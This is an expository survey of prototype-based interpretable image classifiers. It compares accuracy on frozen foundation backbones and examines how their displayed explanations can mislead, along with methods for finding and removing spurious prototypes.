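A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a large collection of images and reused for many tasks. One of the most common is DINOv2, which was trained without class labels. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) attach prototypes to a frozen DINOv2 and call the result ProtoFM. It has only about 1.3 million trainable values, and most of its computation takes place in DINOv2.

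ProtoFM encourages two altered copies of a patch to match the same prototype, as PIP-Net does. It also keeps patch assignments consistent with the similarities the frozen backbone already finds between patches. Training starts with 300 prototypes, and a penalty removes those with little influence. The bird version keeps 74 and uses about six for each prediction.

ProtoFM scored 86.3% on birds, 3.3 points below a linear classifier on the same backbone. It scored 1.1 points below the linear classifier on cat and dog breeds, but 4.2 points above it on cars. Turbé and colleagues also tested ProtoFM on chest X-rays, using a backbone trained on medical images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. ProtoFM reached 86.1% and the linear classifier 88.4%.

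ProtoFM has no ImageNet result, but two related models do. ComFe (Mannix and colleagues) uses a small transformer to summarise each image as five parts, which it compares with three prototypes per class and an equal number for background. DisParQ (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes an image with at most 16 of its 1,024 prototypes and assigns each location in the image to exactly one prototype. It also uses a second set of codes to record how a part differs from its prototype, such as the type of wheel. Without these codes, accuracy drops by 12.2 points.

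| Model | Dataset | Backbone | Accuracy | Baseline | Prototypes | Backbone retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNeXt | Birds, uncropped | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 78.7% | 253 | Yes |
| PIP-Net | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 88.4% | 495 | Yes |
| PIP-Net | PartImageNet | ConvNeXt | 85% | 91% | 262 | Yes |
| ProtoQuant | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.7% | 88.4% | 4,000 | No |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 80.9% | about 10,000 | No |
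| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 82.9% | 84.1% | about 10,000 | No |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 80.7% | about 10,000 | No |
| ProtoFM | Birds | DINOv2-B | 86.3% | 89.6% | 74 | No |
| ProtoFM | Cars | DINOv2-B | 92.4% | 88.2% | 76 | No |
| ComFe | Birds | DINOv2-B | 88.3% | 89.6% | 1,200 | No |
| ComFe | ImageNet | DINOv2-B | 85.6% | 84.5% | 6,000 | No |
| DisParQ | Birds | DINOv2-B | 89.4% | 90.4% | 1,024 | No |
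| DisParQ | ImageNet | DINOv2-B | 83.2% | 83.4% | 1,024 | No |

The baseline for PIP-Net on birds comes from Janusz and colleagues, and the prototype counts for ProtoQuant on ImageNet follow their rule of thumb.

### Which comparisons are fair

ProtoQuant's ImageNet rows are among the fairest comparisons in the table, because the prototype model and its baseline use the same pretrained backbone and differ only in what follows it. The gains in the table deserve more suspicion. For example, ComFe beats a linear classifier on ImageNet by 1.1 points, but its version for DINOv2-B adds a transformer with 32 million trainable parameters. A black-box model with the same addition might have improved as much.

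Baselines also vary from paper to paper. Mannix and colleagues list 84.5% for a linear classifier on DINOv2-B, while Pardyl and colleagues measured 83.4% on a slightly different version of it. This difference is as large as ComFe's gain. On cars, Pardyl and colleagues measured 93.2%, while the other papers list 88.2%. ProtoFM's gain of 4.2 points would become a small loss against the higher figure.

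Pardyl and colleagues also ran PIP-Net and ProtoQuant on DINOv2-B, which removes the differences between backbones. They fed the prototype scores into an ordinary linear classifier, which is not quite the same as the original scoring sheets. On birds, PIP-Net reached 88.9% and ProtoQuant 84.9%, compared with 90.4% for the backbone alone. On PartImageNet, they reached 87.5% and 87.8%, compared with 89.3% for the backbone. PIP-Net's loss there was 1.8 points, far less than the six points in the original paper.

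The loss in accuracy does not seem to grow with the number of classes. With ResNet-50, ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on birds, but DisParQ lost 0.2 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on birds, and ComFe lost accuracy only on birds. Telling similar species apart probably depends on small details that a short list of parts leaves out. With a strong backbone, the loss is typically no more than about three points, though ProtoQuant lost 5.5 on birds.

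### What a frozen backbone leaves unexplained

ProtoPNet's backbone was just as opaque as a frozen one, but ProtoPNet learned its measure of similarity for one task. With a frozen backbone, that measure comes from earlier training, often on data that the auditor cannot inspect.

For ProtoQuant on ImageNet, the backbone had already learned to separate the same 1,000 classes during that earlier training. Much of the classification is therefore complete before any patch reaches the codebook. The small loss in accuracy shows that the codes preserve most of this class separation, but the codes do not explain how the backbone produces it.

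Some designs add unexplained computation. ComFe puts a transformer between the backbone and the prototypes. DisParQ puts one after the prototypes to combine them into a summary of the image for a linear classifier, so its class score is no longer a weighted sum of matches that a person could check by hand. To estimate how much a part mattered, Pardyl and colleagues remove it and run the transformer again, which is closer to a post hoc explanation than to ProtoPNet's score sheet. ProtoQuant adds only a codebook and a layer of weights, but it lost the most accuracy on birds when all three models used DINOv2-B.

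Freezing the backbone helps auditors because many applications can share it, so auditors need not test it from scratch each time. But its faults also spread to all of those applications. Pardyl and colleagues warn that DisParQ inherits the biases of its backbone, and that even a prototype whose pictures look coherent may encode a spurious correlation.

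## When the displayed resemblance misleads

ProtoPNet uses the similarities on its score sheet to compute its answer. Software adds the image crops beside them afterwards for people to look at, and these don't affect the answer. The crops can therefore fail to show what the network computed, even though the prototypes are part of the computation. They show it only if patches that are close in the latent space look alike, the evidence lies inside the crop, and the displayed matches are enough to determine the answer.

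### Compressed photographs

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that, for ProtoPNet's explanations to work, patches with a high similarity should look alike to a person, and patches that look alike to a person should have a high similarity. They designed one experiment to test each requirement.

The more realistic of the two uses JPEG, the common file format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail. Strong compression leaves artefacts, small distortions that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200, at a quality setting of 20%, and left the rest unchanged. A similar difference could arise by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources. The researchers then trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different backbone.

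The researchers tested photographs of the compressed species in two versions, compressed and original. When a network classified the compressed version correctly, they noted its most similar prototype, then measured the original version's similarity to that same prototype. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart, so the similarity score should barely change. In the published examples it dropped sharply with all three backbones, though the paper gives no average.

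The drop also varied across prototypes. For one photograph per backbone, Hoffmann and colleagues charted the 75 highest similarities for the original and compressed versions. The prototypes that ranked highest for the compressed version generally did not rank highest for the original. Two photographs that look the same to a person would therefore come with different explanations.

The predictions also changed. The table compares these networks with ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs and with a third set that serves as a remedy.

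| Backbone | Ordinary training, original test photographs | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half the species compressed in training only | Random compression in training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the compression from the test photographs lowered accuracy by 31 to 36 points. Half of the photographs were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

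When the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, the networks were more accurate than ordinary ProtoPNets, probably because the artefacts narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100. A developer who tested only on photographs from the same sources would have seen higher accuracy and no sign of a problem.

The score sheet would not have helped much. It might correctly show a beak next to a beak with a high similarity, because the training crop contains the artefacts too and the network did use that patch. But a person who sees two beaks will assume that the beak's shape or colour mattered. This mistake is harder to notice than a prototype of an irrelevant feature such as a branch, because the crop shows a real part of the bird.

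As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training photograph the same 50% chance of compression, so that the artefacts no longer carried information about the species. Accuracy on original photographs stayed within two points of ordinary training, and the similarities became much less erratic, although some of the problem remained. The remedy works only for artefacts that the developer has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those in MRI and ultrasound images, cause the same problem, and a person is less likely to notice that an explanation makes no sense in those images.

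PIP-Net, which learns its prototypes from pairs of altered photographs, applies the same idea more broadly, and this seems to help. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that PIP-Net's matches were the most stable, in both location and strength, under minor changes to the image. But a slight change to an image can still activate a different set of prototypes, which Janusz and colleagues, who built ProtoQuant, count among the most critical limitations of these models.

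### Matches that move

The other experiment tested whether a high similarity score means a visible resemblance. Noise too faint for a person to see made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had before, though the model still predicted the correct species. Hoffmann and colleagues tested 200 correctly classified photographs and could move at least one of the five strongest matches to another place in 99.5% of cases with ResNet-18 and 93% with ResNet-34. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) also found that someone can deliberately make prototype explanations misleading.

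The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. It reduced the two success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. These drops of about 20 points are far larger than any caused by using prototypes in the 2019 comparisons.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain why comparing images with prototypes does not by itself make a network robust. They work with a simpler classifier, which gives an image the class of its nearest prototype. Its safety margin in the latent space is

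ε = ½ × (distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class − distance to the nearest prototype of the right class)

If these distances are 5 and 1, the margin is 2, and the image's vector can move by up to 2 in any direction without changing the answer. But unless the backbone's sensitivity is limited, the margin doesn't guarantee the same answer after a tiny change to the image, because that change can move the vector by more than 2.

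The calculation also needs a number L, the most by which the backbone can stretch distances around the image. The image can then change by up to ε/L without changing the answer. With a margin ε of 2 and an L of 4, it can change by up to 0.5. Khan and colleagues encourage a low L by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the backbone if the vectors of the original and noisy versions are further apart than L times the distance between the images.

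In tests on handwritten digits, a prototype classifier with a constrained backbone kept about 53% accuracy under attack, while models with an unconstrained backbone kept almost none under the same attack. This result doesn't guarantee robustness, because training checks the limit on L only on random samples, and the true L may be higher. The tests also used small networks and only ten classes.

Even a real guarantee of this kind would protect only the predicted class, which did not change in the experiment with the head and the stomach. Limiting the backbone's sensitivity should also steady the matches, because the less a vector moves, the less its distance to each prototype can change. It is an open question whether this would work for a ProtoPNet without reducing accuracy too much.

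### Evidence outside the box

The rectangle on a ProtoPNet score sheet suggests that the evidence lies inside it, but that depends on how the backbone computes its vectors. In a typical convolutional layer, each output depends on a 3-by-3 square of the layer below. After two such layers, an output depends on a 5-by-5 square of pixels, and after three on a 7-by-7 square. Layers that shrink the grid make these squares grow faster. The area of the image that a vector can depend on is called its receptive field.

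Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated the receptive fields of the backbones used in earlier part-prototype models. The average receptive field covered 100% of the image for most backbones, and the lowest average was about 70%, for VGG-19. A vector that seems to describe a beak may therefore depend on every pixel in the photograph.

They also object to placing the rectangle by stretching the 7-by-7 grid over the photograph, because the architecture doesn't ensure that each cell describes exactly the area beneath it.

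A receptive field shows only which pixels a vector can depend on, and distant pixels might have very little influence. Measuring their influence requires changing them. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, searched for changes outside the rectangle that would weaken the match inside it. In one example, the similarity fell by 75% although the pixels inside the rectangle stayed the same.

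Of the four models Sacha and colleagues tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures. TesNet, a variant, was the least vulnerable, which they suspect is because it projects patches onto prototypes instead of measuring the distance between them.

As a remedy, they pass each training photograph through the network twice, the second time masking everything outside the region of highest similarity. A penalty then discourages differences between the two similarity maps. Together with randomly masked training images, this made the matches more stable in all four models, but the extra pass added about 40% to the training time. The penalty only discourages the network from using the rest of the image, so an auditor would still have to measure how much influence remains.

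PixPNet, the model that Carmichael and colleagues propose, confines such influence to a known area. It takes its vectors from a layer of the backbone where receptive fields are still small, and an algorithm computes the exact receptive field of each vector. Each pixel in the heat map gets the highest similarity of any vector whose receptive field includes it.

Carmichael and colleagues report that PixPNet improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, but their results on uncropped bird photographs show a trade-off.

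| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

The backbones also differ in other ways, so the receptive field may not explain the whole difference. Still, only the VGG-13 version in this table limits its evidence to roughly a part of a bird, and it is 6.5 points less accurate than the version with no restriction. A region that covers half the photograph shows only very loosely where the evidence is.

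To test the heat maps, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels, from highest-ranked to lowest on the heat map. With the VGG-13 version, restoring 13% of the pixels recovered the original similarity, compared with 84% when they ranked the pixels by the old stretched map. The new map is therefore better at finding the pixels that affect the similarity.

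However, better localization does not make a model more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared PixPNet with a plain ResNet on generated images, randomly changing the image generator's inputs. PixPNet's predictions flipped more often in all four settings. Locating the evidence also does not identify what it is, since a patch with a small receptive field can still contain compression artefacts.

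### Transformers and borrowed evidence

The problem is more serious in vision transformers, because their attention layers let every patch draw on all the others from the start. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much such models rely on information from outside the regions they highlight. They passed each highlighted region through the backbone with all other patches removed, then let the model classify from the results. The table gives the accuracy on birds for four of the models.

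| Model | Whole image available | Each region alone | Each region alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The middle column probably overstates the problem, since these networks had not been trained on isolated regions. The last column is fairer because Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers of each model on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer, which divides the whole bird into a few parts, then recovered most of its accuracy. Its parts therefore contain nearly enough information, even though the original model also used the rest of the image. The other three models did not recover. ProtoViT's regions are especially small, and it reached 44.8% with larger ones.

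A second test does not require isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues painted over one part of the bird with the image's average colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. If the evidence had come from the part, almost all of it should have disappeared. In the four models above, between 66% and 84% remained.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts and passes each through the backbone separately. Some information lies in how the parts combine, so the model also computes a term for each of the 15 pairs. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms. The head term can depend only on the head, and anything that depends on both head and wing appears in the term for that pair.

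With a very large backbone, this model scored 91.9% on birds, compared with 92.6% for a version with unrestricted attention. It scored 3.1 points lower than that version on aircraft and 1.7 points lower on cars. The ranking of its terms by size had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects of removing each part, while none of the other models exceeded 0.34.

This is the strongest of the localization remedies because it limits the evidence to the part by construction and reduces accuracy only slightly. *ProtoMask* (2025) does something similar for prototype models, using segmentation masks, which outline regions of an image, to give the network separate views. But a whole head still contains a lot of evidence, so an auditor who knows that the head contributed most does not know whether the reason was its colour, its outline or the sharpness of the photograph. Compression also leaves artefacts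 in the image of every part of the bird, and a model that processes each part separately can use them just as well.

### The same prototypes, a different answer

Even when the matches look right and the evidence lies inside the boxes, an explanation can mislead if it leaves out too much. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a five-prototype model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

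| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in photograph A | Similarity in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In photograph A, the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. If the display shows only the closest prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. In photograph B, the closest prototype and its similarity are the same, but the emperor penguin wins by 137 points to 115. The display would give the same explanation for both photographs, so that explanation cannot be the whole reason for either answer.

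Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every input that fits it gets the same prediction. They also look for explanations from which no item can be removed without breaking that guarantee.

Their simplest method adds prototypes to the explanation one at a time, from most to least similar. The similarity of each listed prototype is known exactly, while an unlisted one can have any similarity between zero and the lowest value on the list. For each rival class, the method assumes the worst case by giving unlisted prototypes that favour the rival the highest possible similarity and those that favour the predicted class zero. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient. Otherwise the method adds the next prototype and repeats the test.

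If the display for photograph A lists only the royal beak, the other four similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor penguin gets 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 points and the royal penguin gets 40 + 80 = 120. Adding the next prototype, the emperor neck patch with a similarity of 3, means the rest can be no higher than 3. The worst case is then 81 points for the emperor penguin and 95 for the royal penguin, so two prototypes are enough to show that the royal penguin scores higher. The second prototype counts against the answer, so a display that showed only evidence in favour would have left it out.

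Soria and colleagues applied this method to ProtoPNets for seven datasets, each starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Small images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
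| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Only the digits need fewer than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all original-style ProtoPNet explanations, which show a fixed number of top matches, are misleading for these models. That conclusion is a little strong for cars, where correct predictions need only about 12 prototypes, but checking one bird photograph would mean reading 217 comparisons, which is too many to expect of anyone.

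The prototype counts may also be higher than necessary, because the method has to rule out a worst case that combines similarities perhaps no real photograph could produce together. A method that excluded impossible combinations might need fewer prototypes.

Soria and colleagues' other methods partly achieve this by using the positions of the prototypes. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. One stated distance therefore limits the patch's possible distances from many other prototypes. The method adds pairs of patches and prototypes until the answer is certain, then removes any that aren't needed. A refinement combines several distances to confine the patch to a smaller region, but it did not finish within two days on some of the larger datasets.

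On CIFAR-10, where each image has only one patch, this reduced the average number of prototypes for correct predictions from 36.9 to 6.6. On birds, it needed 671 pairs for correct predictions. For wrong predictions it needed all 98,000, which amounts to no explanation. The bird sample was five photographs per species.

These geometric methods assume ordinary distances, but many newer models use cosine similarity. *Beyond L₂*, by the same group, adapts the methods to use angles. If a patch is 20° from one prototype, and the two prototypes are 60° apart, the patch is between 40° and 80° from the other, so their cosine similarity is between 0.17 and 0.77. The simpler method, which lists prototypes in order, works with any measure of similarity, so it needs no change.

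On all six datasets where the sample included wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. An auditor could treat length as a warning sign and first check the predictions that take the most prototypes to guarantee, even if she never reads the full lists.

The guarantee is that any image with the listed latent-space similarities would get the same answer. It does not establish what those similarities mean in terms of beaks or feathers. For a network trained on the half-compressed bird photographs, a formally correct sufficient explanation could consist of pictures of beaks without showing that compression had raised the similarities.

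## Finding and removing spurious prototypes

Many spurious prototypes are easier to spot than compression artefacts, since their crops show sky, a branch or a label on an X-ray. An auditor can go through the list of prototypes and ask the developer to remove the spurious ones. This works only if people find them and the model still performs well without them.

### Coloured squares on bird photographs

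Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, tested both conditions on a fault they had introduced deliberately. They pasted a coloured square into every training photograph of 100 of the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, using a different colour for each species. The square's sides were a fifth as long as the photograph's. The validation and test photographs had no squares. The group, which includes Rudin, trained several ProtoPNets and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign that it had learned the squares.

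The researchers looked through this network's 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that were clearly spurious. They counted a prototype as clearly spurious if its rectangle focused entirely on a square and the three most similar training patches were squares too.

They then recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked them to remove as quickly as possible every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. Participants earned $15 an hour, plus a $10 bonus if they corrected all the errors within 30 minutes.

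Of the 51 people who finished, only four earned the bonus. The researchers rejected 20 submissions because the participant had found at most two of the 27 prototypes or had removed more than two that came from photographs without a square. The published results cover the other 31, so they describe people who had shown some skill at the task. The paper does not report how many of the 27 these people found on average.

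The 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6), about three times the 27 that the researchers had listed, in an average of 33.6 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues examined one participant who had removed all 27. Some of this person's other removals were mistakes. But under a looser standard, which only requires a square to fill most of the rectangle, the participant had also missed seven spurious prototypes. The number of spurious prototypes therefore depends on the standard used, and 27 is the strictest count.

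### Why deletion may not be enough

The simplest repair is to set the weights of the unwanted prototypes to zero. When Donnelly and colleagues did this for the prototypes on each participant's list, validation accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 points. This was probably because the species that lost prototypes were then at a disadvantage, a problem Rudin and colleagues had warned about.

The developer can refit the last layer so that the remaining prototypes make up for the loss. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can fail. If a confounder (an irrelevant feature that goes along with the right answer) is strong enough, the network relies mainly on the prototype for it, and the other prototypes may be too poor to take over. Retraining could improve them, but one of them could become a new prototype for the same confounder,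 because the squares are still in the training photographs and still predict the species.

The severity of the first problem probably depends on how many prototypes are left. Bontempelli and colleagues used two per class. Donnelly and colleagues trained their network with 14 per species, and after they refitted its last layer, accuracy was only 0.6 points below the original.

### Retraining with forbidden patches

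ProtoPDebug, the method that Bontempelli and colleagues propose, retrains the prototypes but penalises them for returning to a known confounder. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the software shows a person the training images that match it best, with the matching region highlighted. The bird experiments used five images per prototype.
2. The person marks the matches that look spurious, and can also mark especially good ones.
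3. The software cuts out each marked region, computes its vector and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid patches. The person can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them. Snow, for example, may be a fair clue for winter but not for a wolf.
4. The network trains again with two extra terms, and the next round begins. The process ends when the person finds no more confounders.

The new training objective is

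usual ProtoPNet loss + λ₁ × forgetting + λ₂ × remembering

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the extra terms. For each class, the forgetting term takes the highest similarity between any of its prototypes and any of its forbidden patches, then averages these values over the classes. If a species has two prototypes, with similarities of 6 and 1 to a forbidden patch of sky, it contributes 6, and training pushes the closer prototype away from the sky. The remembering term works the other way, rewarding prototypes for staying close to valid patches.

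Bontempelli and colleagues tried this on five bird species that ProtoPNet often recognised by their backgrounds. In each round, ten new lay participants judged whether the highlighted patches showed part of the bird or only background. They averaged six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. At first the network had learned branches for two of the species and sky for a third. After the first correction it mostly avoided these, but it learned the sea for another species. After the second, the participants accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed birds and false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.69.

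In recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and forbade only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body. A score of 0.54 is still poor, and they expect a medical expert could improve it further.

The repair can also make the model's prototypes harder to trace. In the first version of their paper, Bontempelli and colleagues report that projection tended to move prototypes closer to confounders, so they switched it off. Without projection, a prototype no longer has an exact source in a training photograph.

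### Choosing from a Rashomon set

Donnelly and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing many alternative models in advance. These models come from a Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type that perform almost equally well.

Finding every good network would be infeasible, so the researchers keep the backbone and the prototypes fixed and vary only the last layer. They accept any last layer whose training loss is below a limit, which in the user study was 20% above the lowest possible loss. Near its lowest point, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl:

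loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

Here w is the list of weights, w\* is the best list, and the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid around w\*, or an ellipse if there are only two weights.

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves a flat slice of the ellipsoid. Every point in the slice is a last layer that does not use the prototype and still meets the limit. The slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can remove another prototype in the same way.

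An invented example with two similar prototypes shows how the other weights adjust. Suppose the best weights are both 1, the loss may rise by at most 0.5, and

extra loss = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² + 1.6 (w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1)

Setting w₁ to 0 and leaving w₂ at 1 gives an extra loss of 1, which is too much. Raising w₂ to 1.8 reduces the extra loss to 0.36, which is acceptable, because the larger weight on the second prototype makes up for most of what the first contributed. If the prototypes had nothing in common, the last term would be missing and the extra loss could not fall below 1. The slice would then miss the ellipse, and the software would report that it cannot remove the first prototype.

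The same adjustment happens in real models. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype for the least auklet, a small seabird, another prototype's weight increased from 5.0 to 9.0.

With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the last layer has 400,000 weights, and H would have 160 billion entries. The researchers therefore let each prototype count only towards its own species, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries. They prepared the set in under 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and each removal then took at most a few seconds.

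To compare the remedies, they applied four methods to the prototypes that each participant had removed.

| Method | Average computing time | Average change in validation accuracy (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | almost none | −6.4 | 2.9 |
| Deletion and refitting the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 | 10.4 |
| Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 | 0.7 |

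ProtoPDebug had the best average but was unpredictable, and some of its models were much less accurate than the original. It also left more spurious prototypes in place. After feedback from the participant who had found all 27, the ProtoPDebug model still had 21 spurious prototypes (6.3% of its total). The model from the Rashomon set had seven (0.5%), all of which the participant had overlooked.

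The Rashomon set needed about a forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time. The saving on the whole job is smaller, because people need about half an hour to look at the prototypes with either method. The Rashomon set offers no real gain in accuracy over refitting the last layer, but it is faster and stricter. This kind of refitting only penalises the weights of deleted prototypes, so those weights can increase again.

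The accuracy figures are a poor measure of the repair because the validation photographs had no squares that could mislead the network, and removing a spurious prototype does not create a good one. A more direct test would be to add squares of the wrong colour to new photographs and count the errors before and after the repair, but Donnelly and colleagues do not report one.

The guarantee also has a weakness, because the limit applies to the loss on the training data, which contain the confounder. The more a model relies on a spurious prototype, the more removing it raises that loss, and the more likely the software is to refuse the removal. Donnelly and colleagues normally allow the loss to rise by 10%, but they doubled this limit for the user study because the squares made the training loss a less accurate guide to performance.

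In a model that classifies seven kinds of skin lesion, ten of the 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the software refused to remove the tenth. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The refusal is a useful warning, as they say, but it may also mean that the model depends on something it should not use.

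One solution was to add 25 new prototypes from randomly chosen training patches. Nine of these showed mainly background, so the researchers removed them along with all ten original targets. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original model.

### Coloured patches next to skin lesions

In a widely used collection of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, half of the images of benign lesions contain a coloured calibration patch, but none of the images of malignant lesions do. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) used these images to train PIP-Net, a model that adds up non-negative evidence from its prototypes.

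The researchers already knew about the patches and had masks showing their locations. They counted a prototype as related to the patches if at least 20% of the places where the model found it overlapped with a patch. They set the weights of the 43 prototypes that met this threshold to zero, without retraining the model.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
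| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The last row reports the direct test missing from the bird experiment. Adding a coloured patch made the model classify most malignant lesions as benign before the repair, but made little difference afterwards.

Deletion alone was enough here, probably because the model had learned other signs of a benign lesion. The average number of prototypes it found in a benign image with a patch fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but those were almost always enough to classify the image correctly. Overall test accuracy fell slightly, so a developer choosing between the two versions on accuracy would have kept the faulty one.

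### What inspection can miss

Donnelly and colleagues write that users "can easily identify flaws in ProtoPNets". Their study only partly supports this, since they rejected 20 of 51 submissions in a search for brightly coloured squares. The skin experiment does not test the claim, because the researchers used masks of a known confounder to find the prototypes.

Nauta and colleagues give a better example in the same paper, where they also trained PIP-Net to detect hip fractures. When they inspected the prototypes, they found that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture responded only to one X-ray view. Emergency staff take this view when a patient cannot move, which often means that the hip is broken. After the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model abstained on about half of the images with that view because the remaining prototypes provided no evidence either way. It had relied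 entirely on the type of view for those images. Someone who did not know when hospitals use this view might not have noticed the problem.

Even with that knowledge, some cases remain unclear. One of the most important fracture prototypes in the hip model showed the joint, although the fracture was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues, who worked with a trauma surgeon, suggest that the prototype may detect signs of bone degeneration. These signs become more common with age, so they could be a reasonable indicator of risk, but they are not the fracture itself.

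Review time also depends on the number of prototypes. Donnelly's participants spent little more than a second on each of the 1,509 prototypes, which may be enough to spot a bright square. At the pace of the ProtoPDebug study, with five images per prototype and six seconds per image, one person would need about 12.5 hours to review the same network. ProtoQuant's roughly 10,000 ImageNet prototypes would take about 83 hours, and the skin model's 119 would take about one hour.

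Mixed prototypes, which stand for several things at once, also cause difficulty. Elhadri and colleagues point out that methods based on human feedback need prototypes with a single clear meaning. In a PIP-Net model for ankle fractures, for example, one prototype responded mainly to casts and splints but also to soft tissue in a few images. A reviewer who sees only the casts will remove the prototype without knowing that this also removes its response to soft tissue.

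Unexpected confounders are the hardest case. Participants in both bird studies knew what to look for, either coloured squares or background. In images of breast tissue, even judging what is relevant takes a specialist. Choukali, Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, asked a team of pathologists to score how much medically relevant information each prototype contained. They used a team because physicians disagree about which regions matter.

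Choukali and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. They noticed that ProtoPNet relied more on irrelevant regions when there were few classes, so they divided benign and malignant images into artificial subclasses by similarity. They report that this improved accuracy by 8% and the relevance of the prototypes by 18%. In their experiments with birds, the problem disappeared when there were many classes, but that does not seem to hold generally, because Lin and Wright trained a ProtoPNet on all 200 species and found that five of its ten prototypes for the American goldfinch showed background.

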